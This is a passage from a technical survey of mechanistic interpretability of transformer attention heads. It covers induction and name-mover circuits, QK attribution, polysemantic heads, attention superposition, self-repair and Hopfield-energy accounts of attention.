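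The circuit was better at predicting mistakes. If the model picks the right name by detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence was about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but both results are in the direction it predicts.

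Earlier researchers could not say whether the signal about John's position contained his place in the whole sentence, the distance between his two mentions, or something else. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* used sparse autoencoders and found that the model instead tracks whether the repeated name's first mention came before or after the word "and".

They checked this without the autoencoders by running altered prompts and patching in the outputs of the two attention layers that contain induction heads. Changing the names, adding text at the start and adding text between the two mentions of "John" preserved about 93% of the preference, relative to removing those outputs. Replacing only "and" with "alongside" preserved about 43%. The earlier account had identified the right heads but misdescribed what they passed on. The result also depends heavily on the prompts, since all the original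 sentences came from 15 templates, and a signal about "and" can only help in text that joins names that way.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

For the Aunt Sally prompt, an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns showed only that "Sally" features at the first "Sally" contributed directly to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used a method called QK attribution to explain why the model attended there.

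The method follows from the score formula. Say that a sparse autoencoder finds features fₘ with strengths aₘ at the attending position, and features gₙ with strengths bₙ at the earlier one. Replacing each residual stream with the sum of its features and multiplying out gives

attention score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

Each term measures how much one query feature and one key feature together raise or lower the attention score. A separate calculation measures how much of the effect on the output came through each head, so researchers know which heads to examine.

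Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and found both halves of the induction circuit, though neither quite matched the textbook version. The heads moved "Aunt" information to "Sally" mainly because a query feature for first names matched a key feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This analysis left out the effect of position, so the heads may also favour nearby titles. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads appeared to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

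The intervention targeted heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt", between 3% and 10% of all heads. It removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores, so their OV circuits could still copy "Sally" if the heads attended there. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This separates matching from copying much more cleanly than removing whole heads would, because those heads may have several unrelated functions.

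It took that many heads partly because other heads compensated. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

A longer name shows why one label per match is not enough. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches that raised the score at "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched the same feature on the other side. The cross terms were weak. With invented numbers, the contributions might look like this:

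| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3 | 0.1 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | −0.1 | 2 |

These add up to a score of 5. A match between a single direction in the query and a single direction in the key could not produce this table, because each row would be a multiple of the other, so large numbers on the diagonal would require large cross terms. The matrix therefore has a rank of at least two. The real case involves several further interactions, including a general tendency of these heads to attend to names.

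The quality of the terms depends on the quality of the features. Some researchers split up the same scores without a dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small groups of directions where queries and keys align. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the query and key matrices into parts and studies how pairs of parts interact. By contrast, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses features and extends the sum to the head's output. Each term can then be read as a rule that makes one feature more or less likely when a second appears earlier in the text and a third appears at the current token. This is the same "keep … in mind" pattern, with features in place of tokens.

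### Matching on a sound

The QK circuit compares features, so it can match words that are not identical. Olsson and colleagues had already found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched related but different text. One attended to the corresponding word in a translation. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one. Olsson and colleagues could not explain how these heads made the comparison.

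In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) analyzed one case, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis is a tool for viewing what a head does across ordinary text. In one poem, a head at "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. QK attribution showed that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

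Only the matching was loose. The OV circuit then worked as it does in any literal induction head, taking the line break and promoting another one. So the head used the rhyme to predict that the line was over, and it did not choose the rhyming word.

Luger and colleagues report that induction heads in early layers mostly match exact tokens and that those in middle layers match more loosely. They found heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of different lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". This makes "matching and copying" a much broader account than the original rule, which is risky because if any shared property can count as a match, the account will fit almost any completion after the fact. Researchers can use it to predict a completion only if they name the feature beforehand. The Aunt Sally experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the poem,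 because the researchers removed the named feature and the completion changed.

### Scores compete

QK attribution explains a single attention score, but the head's output depends on attention weights, and softmax computes each weight from all the scores. Suppose "Sue" has a score of 5 and the only two other positions each have a score of 2. "Sue" then gets about 91% of the weight. If one of the other scores rises to 6, "Sue" gets about 27%, even though its score and the QK attribution of that score are unchanged.

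The formula partly solves this problem. The ratio between two positions' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and that difference is also a sum of feature terms. A term that adds 3 to both scores cancels, however large it looks in the list. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) helps find such terms by separating the average part of queries and keys from the part specific to each token. Apart from any adjustment for position, a term that involves only the average key adds the same amount to every position's score, so it can't affect where the head attends.

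Choosing which positions to compare in a text with thousands of them is harder. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including those that lower a score, but they still have to search for the important ones by hand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead applies softmax across features to estimate how much attention each query feature would give each key feature. But that softmax includes every feature in the dictionary, and most of them are absent from any given prompt.

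Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use the competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A higher scores. The Gemma head that attends to a preceding apostrophe, or to the beginning-of-text marker if there is no apostrophe, behaves this way. Studying only its score for the marker would not reveal why the head attends to the marker in some sentences but not others.

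## Is the single attention head the right unit to explain?

An attention head may do unrelated things in different texts, and several heads may have to act together to compute anything useful. Names such as "induction head" and "name mover" can therefore mislead, because they suggest a one-to-one match between heads and jobs.

### Counting characters with several heads

Old emails, court rulings and source code often limit lines to a fixed width. To continue such text, a model must predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. Its input doesn't include token lengths or the line width, so it has to work out both. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting line breaks in the right places.

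The model estimates how many characters are in the current line, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space. One test prompt stopped 42 characters into a line of about 50, where the likely next word was "aluminum". With its space and full stop, that word needs ten characters, more than the roughly eight left, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

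Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the heads switch at different points. Suppose a head attends to the line break for 5 tokens, then to the 10 most recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of around 5 × 4 = 20 characters. Once the line break is out of range, the line must have at least 15 tokens, so the head writes an estimate of around 15 × 4 = 60. The head also adjusts its estimate for unusually long or short tokens.

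One such head can do little more than distinguish short lines from long ones. The five together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The comparison with the line width also takes several heads. Each of these "boundary heads" attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full, but each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end. One head's output is almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The outputs of other boundary heads vary most in the ranges where this one's changes little, so the sum of all the heads' outputs can distinguish all the distances. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that more must exist.

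Interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that holds the character count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with one from elsewhere in a line changed whether the model broke the line.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models and tasks. In Claude, the character counts lie in order along a smooth curve. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 for quantities such as bracket depth and indentation. They found such curves when the model could get the quantity from the current token alone. When it had to combine information from several positions, as it does when counting characters, the representations were more complicated or had no clear order.

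### One head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues examined what a head from the line-breaking study does in ordinary text. The head attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps to measure line width. It also joins split years and split words. Claude's tokenizer cuts the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". Few of the examples they examined fell outside these three groups.

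Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three apparent jobs might be one. To check, the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. A head like this, with several unrelated jobs, is called polysemantic. Luger and colleagues propose a stronger test but have not done it. They would build three new heads that each do one of the jobs and show that together they reproduce the original.

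Even the simplest of the three jobs had a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions revealed. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attribution had shown a feature for "1" matching a feature for the three digits that followed, as one would expect from a head that joins any year between 1000 and 1999. Someone who had studied only a few dozen examples would have wrongly included the years after 1986 in their description of the head.

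What a head does in other contexts can also affect completions. Some heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in records of code changes these heads attend instead to the delimiter "@@". They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then put some of their attention on "@@", which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The researchers had therefore predicted an error on one task from what the same heads do on another, which they could not have done from the line-breaking examples alone.

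### The answer-selection head

A head that seems to do many things may also have a single function broader than its name suggests. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. A few heads attended from the end of the prompt to the option with a "correct answer" feature and copied its letter.

To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it at A or C, changing only the keys. This changed the letter the model chose. The experiment explains how the model finds an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it marks the right one, because reconstruction error hid most of what reached the "correct answer" feature from other positions.

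Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads across ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head was active in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark, and the OV circuit copied that content.

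Unlike the line-width head, this head showed no clusters in the plots. But each kind of text activated its own set of features, so the researchers needed another way to tell whether the head was doing one job or many. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest matches also marked relevant content, even though they were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The same check on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, found only other features for years.

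Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, retrieving marked content. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Relevant content" is as vague as "any shared property" was for loosely matching induction heads. The steering result is much stronger evidence, but it covers only multiple-choice questions.

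### Why heads are harder to describe than neurons

In attention superposition, the opposite of polysemanticity, a layer spreads one task over several heads, so the task can't be identified from any single head. For neurons in an MLP layer, polysemanticity and superposition go together. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it responds to both French text and DNA sequences, its output alone doesn't distinguish them, and later layers need the output of other neurons to do so.

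A head can write along many directions, up to the number of entries in its value vector. The line-width head could therefore write information about years along one direction and about line breaks along another, and later layers could separate the two without help from other heads. A head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and Luger and colleagues have not determined which is true of the line-width head.

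A head is hard to describe because it has a high rank (a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses). For a neuron, researchers need to know what activates it and what it writes. A head with queries and keys of 128 numbers can sum up to 128 separate matches, each between a direction at the attending position and a direction at an earlier one. The "Aunt Mary Sue" example needed at least two such matches. Luger and colleagues say that researchers have interpreted objects with ranks of roughly 2 to 6, and that some heads may need a far higher rank.

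In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by rebuilding attention patterns from rank-one matches. They could not get close to the original patterns with a reasonable number of active matches. They suspected that doing so may be impossible, although a flaw in their training setup could also explain the failure.

The same researchers reported significant evidence of attention superposition. They trained a replacement for an attention layer and let each of its features combine attention patterns from several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. Yet in 2026, Luger and colleagues at the same company wrote that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

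These statements are compatible. The comparison by Jermyn and colleagues is good evidence that single heads are inefficient units, but it doesn't identify a particular job that makes sense only when the heads are viewed as a group. Luger and colleagues are asking for such a job, and they don't count the line-breaking heads because each of those makes sense on its own.

### Self-repair

Removing a head can cause later heads to perform its function. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name movers took over when the usual name movers were removed.

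Self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "Sally", and removing it causes a later head to add 2 more than before. The logit falls by only 1. If the later head compensates by attending to different positions, researchers can prevent this by freezing its attention pattern, and the logit will then fall by 3.

Both numbers are correct. The fall of 1 measures how much the model depends on the head, and the fall of 3 measures what the head contributed in the intact model. An account of what a head does describes that contribution, so a small effect from ordinary ablation is weak evidence against the account.

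Kamath and colleagues suspect that self-repair occurred in the Aunt Sally experiment, with later heads attending to "Sally" once the earlier ones stopped doing so. They left a closer study for future work.

### Splitting up what a layer writes

If heads are the wrong units, one alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole attention layer and study the features it finds. The layer's output is a sum over heads, so a job that several heads share can appear as one feature, and the different jobs of a polysemantic head can appear as separate features. Jermyn and colleagues found features for induction and for succession (continuing a sequence such as Monday, Tuesday). Researchers have also used such autoencoders to find the signal about "and" in the circuit that chooses between two names. But these features show only what information arrives at a position, not where it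 came from, and the heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt.

Multi-token transcoders, the replacement layers in the single-head comparison above, keep more of this information. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another through its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns, so researchers can see where information comes from, where it goes, and which heads carry it. One feature attended to surprising tokens, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

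Low-rank sparse attention learns new QK circuits instead of reusing the original attention patterns. Luger and colleagues say that groups of features share these circuits. The circuits still have full rank, so they are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary head.

All three methods give each feature a single output direction. This suits narrow jobs but breaks up broad ones. An induction head can copy any name, which takes many directions, so the methods describe it as many separate features. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow and broad jobs by grouping features that use the same heads. They found groups of every size, with no gap between small groups and large ones.

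Even a whole layer may be too small a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that some jobs extend across layers.

### Splitting up where a head attends

Other methods start from the QK circuit. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, writes it as a sum of rank-one parts:

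W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

attention score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each part matches one direction uₖ at the attending position with one direction vₖ at the earlier position, and σₖ sets its strength. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat these directions as channels through which earlier components influence a head. They list every combination of an earlier component and a direction, then remove the most influential combinations one at a time until the head's attention weight drops below a threshold. They recompute the softmax after each removal, so the method accounts for competition between positions.

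For sentences with two names, this reduced the average circuit in GPT-2 small to 154 connections, from 639 with an earlier version of the method. Most connections used only one direction. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed an automated test of interpretability, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

A list of heads is not enough because the same heads can receive different signals. In GPT-2, both the circuit and the signals its heads received changed with the order of the two names. When Franco and colleagues translated the task, the model reused many of the same heads, but they often received signals specific to the language.

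*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to OV circuits as well. It uses the results to place heads in a continuous space according to what they do, instead of sorting them into named types. This placement would suit heads that differ by degree.

Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, and a head with queries of 64 numbers has at most 64 useful pairs of them. If a head responds to more features than that, or to features that aren't at right angles, some singular vectors will be mixtures of features.

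The contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues avoid the restriction by starting from a feature that a researcher chooses. For each query q, the researcher finds one key k that matches it on this feature and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. Then

ΔC = average of qkᵀ when the feature matches − average of qkᵀ when it doesn't

The subtraction removes whatever the two cases share. The size and directions of the remaining matrix show how many dimensions the head uses for the feature, and which ones.

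Lee and colleagues tested the method on single heads that they trained to find one item among 16 using two known features. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough for both features. Swapping two keys' coordinates in those dimensions moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the method gave the wrong number. It also can't discover a job that nobody has thought to test for. For example, nobody studying line breaks would have thought to test whether a head also handles years.

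### Does parameter decomposition supply the missing example?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Unlike singular vectors, these pieces can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token, and training favors using as few as possible.

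Training also removes the supposedly unnecessary pieces in different combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the model's output. Simpler tests can mislead because, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, even though removing just one would change the output.

A small circuit can also look complete because it produces the answer, even when it leaves out most of what normally contributes to that answer. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586, while a circuit of six pieces gave it 0.895. When the researchers restored the most damaging combination of other pieces they found, the probability fell below 0.0005.

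The model in these experiments had 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each. In its second layer, one head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others did the same to a lesser degree. One query piece and one key piece, both spanning several heads, appeared to produce this pattern. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads mostly seemed to read different information from the previous token, so they were probably not just duplicates.

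This is an example of several heads sharing a computation in a model trained on ordinary text. It only partly meets the request by Luger and colleagues, because anyone looking at the main head alone would recognise it as a previous-token head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also does not call the result superposition, a term it reserves for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over.

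Another reason for caution about the ablation is that it removes the query piece, which is in use at about 97% of tokens, from all the heads at once. If each head had separately learned to attend to recent tokens by reading the same nearly constant direction, the method could have merged these separate behaviors into one piece, and the ablation would give the same result.

Some jobs in this model were less widely spread. Two pairs of pieces that link verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" worked mostly through one head, and to a lesser extent through a second.

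The decomposition also loses much of the model's ability. With only the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. Luger and colleagues suggest testing attention-decomposition methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a demanding test for parameter decomposition too, since a good method should separate the head's three functions and show that one of them stops at 1986.

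## Does attention settle on what best fits all the constraints?

The accounts of induction heads and name movers each explain a single component, whereas an older theory from cognitive science describes the whole process of understanding a sentence. In this theory, many weak pieces of evidence influence each other until the system settles into the state that fits them best. Some researchers have argued that attention works this way, and one version of the argument includes an exact equation.

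### Conditions that push on each other

Readers connect "with a bat" to "hit" in "A boy hit a man with a bat", but connect "with a beard" to "man" in "A boy hit a man with a beard". McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, use this pair to explain mutual constraint satisfaction, an idea they take from the psychologist David Rumelhart. The grammar of a sentence depends on what its words mean, and the meaning depends on the grammar, so a reader can't finish working out one before starting on the other. In another example, the same scrawl in Rumelhart's handwriting is pasted into two sentences, and readers see it as "went" in the one about Jack and Jill and as "event" in the one about the pole vault.

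A toy network for the bat and beard sentences needs two units, each of which can be +1 or −1. Unit A is +1 if the phrase goes with "hit" and −1 if it goes with "man". Unit B is +1 if the phrase names something to hit people with and −1 if it names part of a person. A positive connection between the units represents the constraint that they should agree. The word "beard" pushes B to −1, and the connection then pushes A to −1 too. The constraint is soft, because strong enough evidence from elsewhere that A should be +1 could outweigh it and push B toward +1.

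In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield gave networks like this an energy, which *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) writes as

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ

Here qᵢ is the state of unit i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j. Two units with a positive connection lower the energy when their states have the same sign. The units update one at a time, each switching to the sign of its total input. If the connections are symmetric (Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ) and no unit connects to itself, an update never raises the energy, so the network eventually stops changing, or "settles". Paul Smolensky's harmony theory of 1986 used a similar quantity with the sign reversed, so that a network moves towards higher harmony instead of lower energy.

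### From reading to attention

McClelland and colleagues illustrate attention with "John hit the ball with the bat". The query at "bat" matches "hit" closely and "with" to some extent, so the resulting weighted average is closer to the baseball sense of "bat" than to the animal sense. BERT repeats this over many layers, so words that context has already shaped then shape other words. McClelland and colleagues argue that this is how BERT carries out the mutual constraint satisfaction that Rumelhart envisioned.

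They invented the vectors in this example, and they did not test whether BERT's layers settle. Swapping "bat" for "beard" does change a model's interpretation, but this is weak evidence for the theory, since any model that uses context should show such a change.

Their claim is also specifically about BERT, which reads in both directions. In an earlier version of the paper, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019) list this as a key ingredient, because in "John reached the bank of the river" the last word determines the meaning of "bank". For models that read from left to right, such as those that write completions, they describe only "left-to-right constraint propagation". This is a weaker claim, because no information flows back to earlier words.

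A review by Jacobs and MacDonald (2024), *Constraint satisfaction in large language models*, is even more modest. Constraint theories were hard to test in the late 20th century because the important constraints were numerous and varied with context, and researchers lacked the computing power and text to model them. Language models remove those obstacles, so Jacobs and MacDonald propose using them to test theories of how people understand language, starting with ambiguous words. They add that gaps remain in our understanding of how people and models combine information. A model can be useful for such tests whether or not its attention layers settle.

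### An energy whose update looks like attention

The exact version comes from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. Hopfield's original network can store only about 0.138 patterns per unit if it is to recall them with few errors. Later designs store far more by using a sharper energy, and Ramsauer and colleagues extended one of these from binary to continuous states:

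E(ξ) = −β⁻¹ log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant

The vectors xᵢ are the stored patterns, ξ is the current state, and β sets how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns. The first term is low when the state points towards a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. With the patterns as the columns of a matrix X, the update is

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

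An attention head performs this calculation, with the state as the query, the patterns as both keys and values, and β equal to 1/√d. The gradient of the energy is ξ − X softmax(β Xᵀξ), so each update is a step of gradient descent with a step size of 1. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that as the update is repeated, the energy always converges to its value at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

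For the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a starting state of (0.8, 0.4), the dot products are 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying them by β = 8 gives 6.4 and 3.2, and softmax then gives the first pattern a weight of 0.961. The new state is (0.961, 0.039), and the next update raises the first pattern's weight to 0.999. At β = 1, that weight is 0.599 after the first update and 0.549 after the second. The table leaves out the constant in the energy.

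| | Start | After one update | After two | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, β = 8 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.961, 0.039) | (0.999, 0.001) | almost (1, 0) |
| Energy, β = 8 | −0.405 | −0.499 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| State, β = 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.599, 0.401) | (0.549, 0.451) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Energy, β = 1 | −0.913 | −0.938 | −0.942 | −0.943 |

The energy falls in both cases, but at β = 8 the network recalls one memory and at β = 1 it drifts to the average of the two. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) shows that the energy has a single valley whenever βσ² is below 2, where σ is the largest singular value of X. In this example σ is 1, so the change comes at β = 2. Longer patterns increase σ, which has the same effect as raising β, so a head with a fixed scale of 1/√d can either recall one memory or average them, depending on the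 length of its keys. With more than two patterns, the state can also settle near the average of a few that resemble each other and differ from all the rest.

The "memories" here are the keys at the positions a head can attend to, not facts that the model learned in training. The model computes new keys for every prompt.

The energy also doesn't quite express what Rumelhart had in mind. At high β, the logarithm of the sum is close to the largest single score, so the energy is low when the state fits one pattern, however badly it fits the others. For example, the state (1, 0) can have low energy even though it has nothing in common with the pattern (0, 1). This is recall of a single pattern, whereas constraint satisfaction adds up how well the state meets each constraint. Adding the energies of several heads comes closer to Rumelhart's idea, because the best state then has to fit at least one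 pattern in each head.

### One step or many

A transformer applies each attention layer once, so it performs only one update. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that if the patterns are well separated, a single update brings the state very close to the resting point, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. In the example at β = 8, the first update covered most of the distance. At β = 1, it left the state well short of the average, so a single update approximates settling poorly when a head spreads its attention.

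Ramsauer and colleagues also used their theory to classify BERT's heads. For each head, they counted how many of the largest attention weights were needed to reach a total of 0.90. Many heads in the lower layers needed the weights of more than half the tokens, which the researchers interpreted as averaging over everything. The middle layers often had some heads that needed between 1/8 and 1/2 of the tokens and others that needed no more than 1/32. Heads in the last layers mostly needed between 1/32 and 1/8.

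These counts measure how widely heads spread their attention, and they would be the same if there were no energy function. A head that has no effect because it puts 90% of its weight on [SEP] would still be counted as recalling a single memory.

### Keys, values and the residual stream

The Hopfield update compares the state with the stored patterns and returns a mixture of those same patterns, whereas attention compares a query with keys and returns a mixture of values. Ramsauer and colleagues account for this difference by multiplying the update's result by a value matrix, but their convergence proof doesn't cover that extra step.

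Two later papers work out when an ordinary head, including its value and output matrices, takes a true gradient step. They are Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, and Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*. Hold the vectors xⱼ at the attended positions fixed and let only the current vector xᵢ move. In the notation used earlier for the QK and OV circuits, with αⱼ for the attention weights, the energy and the two updates are

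energy at position i = −β⁻¹ log Σⱼ exp(β xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

gradient step of size η adds η Σⱼ αⱼ W_QK xⱼ

attention head adds Σⱼ αⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The two match for every input only if W_OV = η W_QK, which means the head must write exactly what would make the current position match its targets better.

Induction is still possible with the two circuits tied together, but the head would have to write along every link it uses for matching. In the Aunt Sally circuit, the induction head matches "Aunt" at the current position with prev(Aunt) at "Sally". If the circuits were tied, this match would also add more of the "Aunt" feature at the current position, which already has it. To write say(Sally) as well, the head's QK circuit would need a second link, between say(Sally) and "Sally".

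Ordinary training doesn't impose this tie. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that learned value matrices often aren't restricted to the required form, which makes the model more flexible. Alswaidan and Varner write that every attention head implicitly minimises the Hopfield energy, but their derivation sets keys equal to values, so it doesn't support the claim for ordinary heads.

Transformers also differ from the Hopfield update in that the residual stream adds to the state instead of replacing it, which corresponds to dropping the ½‖ξ‖² term. In the example at β = 1, adding gives weights of 0.599, 0.645 and 0.708, so the state now moves away from the average. Rescaling the state to length 1 before each comparison, a crude version of the normalisation in real transformers, gives weights of 0.610, 0.595 and 0.586, so the state drifts towards the average again. Whether repeated attention recalls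 or averages therefore depends on details that the Hopfield equation leaves out.

### Symmetric weights and the causal mask

Hopfield's guarantee relied on symmetric connections, but attention scores are usually not symmetric. Asymmetry is useful for language because a symmetric score can represent that two words go together but not which governs the other. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates this by comparing "the bank approved the loan" with "the loan approved the bank".

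In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) computed W_QK for every layer of trained models and compared the size of its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. W_QK was consistently more symmetric in models that read in both directions, such as BERT and ModernBERT, than in left-to-right models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. They attribute the difference to the training objective. Training a model to fill in hidden words uses each word in a pair as both context and target, while training it to predict the next word uses the earlier word in the pair only as context.

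This fits the distinction that McClelland and colleagues drew between BERT and left-to-right models, and it was measured in ordinary trained models, which is rare in the energy literature. But a more symmetric W_QK need not be symmetric, and even a perfectly symmetric one would not make the head's output a gradient step.

Asymmetry doesn't prevent the energy from falling if only one position moves at a time. It can when all positions move together and share one energy, as in Rumelhart's picture. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gradient of this shared energy has two parts. The first resembles ordinary attention and moves a position towards the keys it attends to. The second moves it towards the queries of the positions that attend to it. Ordinary attention lacks the second part, so its updates are not guaranteed to lower the energy.

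A shared energy requires later words to influence earlier ones, but the causal mask in a left-to-right model lets each word attend only to itself and the words before it. In "A boy hit a man with a beard", the vectors at "hit", "man" and "with" are the same in every layer whether the sentence ends in "beard" or "bat". The model can still work out the right interpretation at "beard" by attending to "man", so the completion can depend on all the words.

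That leaves a more limited kind of settling, in which each position reaches its best state given the earlier positions. Ren and colleagues argue that this suits language models, which cache the keys and values of earlier tokens while processing the current one.

### Different weights in each layer

Settling requires repeated steps down the same energy. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own matrices, so even if every head took a perfect gradient step, the next layer would descend a different energy, and a step that lowers one may raise the other. Each layer also updates the vectors at earlier positions, and the MLP layers in between change every vector.

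The layers might be more alike in practice than the architecture suggests. *Hyper-SET* (2025) cites studies that found that the middle layers of large models have similar representations, that many deeper layers are redundant, and that some intermediate layers can swap places with little harm. We would expect these findings if the middle layers repeated one procedure, but also if each made a small, independent change, so they are weak evidence for a common energy.

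Hoover and colleagues point out that even if all layers of a conventional transformer shared the same weights, there would be no reason to expect it to reach a fixed point.

### Models built to settle

Several groups responded to these mismatches by building new models that satisfy the premises. Their results show what such models can do, but they are not evidence that GPT or Claude does the same thing.

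Hoover and colleagues replaced the stack of layers with a single block that the model applies repeatedly. The block's energy has two terms, which measure how well the tokens fit each other and how well each token fits a set of learned memories. They hid half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in photographs and ran the block for 12 steps. Early on, attention carried rough structure from the visible patches to the hidden ones, and later the learned memories sharpened the result. The model filled in texture well but sometimes missed global structure, such as the second eye of a dog. The model had no causal mask, and the tests did not include language.

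*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text by giving each token an energy that depends only on itself and earlier tokens. With a suitable step size, the first token's energy falls until it settles, then the second token's does, and so on. A later token's energy can rise until the earlier tokens have settled. In a 30-step run on nested arithmetic such as SUM(2, MAX(4, 13, 1)), every token ended with lower energy than it started with.

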